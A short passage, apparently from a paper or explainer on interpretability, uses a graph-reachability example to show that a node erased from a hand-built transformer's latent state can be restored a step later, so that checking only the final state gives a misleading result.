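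In the transformer that Zhu and colleagues constructed by hand, a removed candidate can return within one step. Suppose A links to B and C, B links only to D, and C links only to F. After one step, the latent state contains A, B and C. If we erase B, the next state contains F but not D, as we would expect if the model uses both nodes. But A is still in the state, so that step also restores B, and D appears one step later. Anyone who measured only the last state would find D there as usual and wrongly conclude that the model had never used B.
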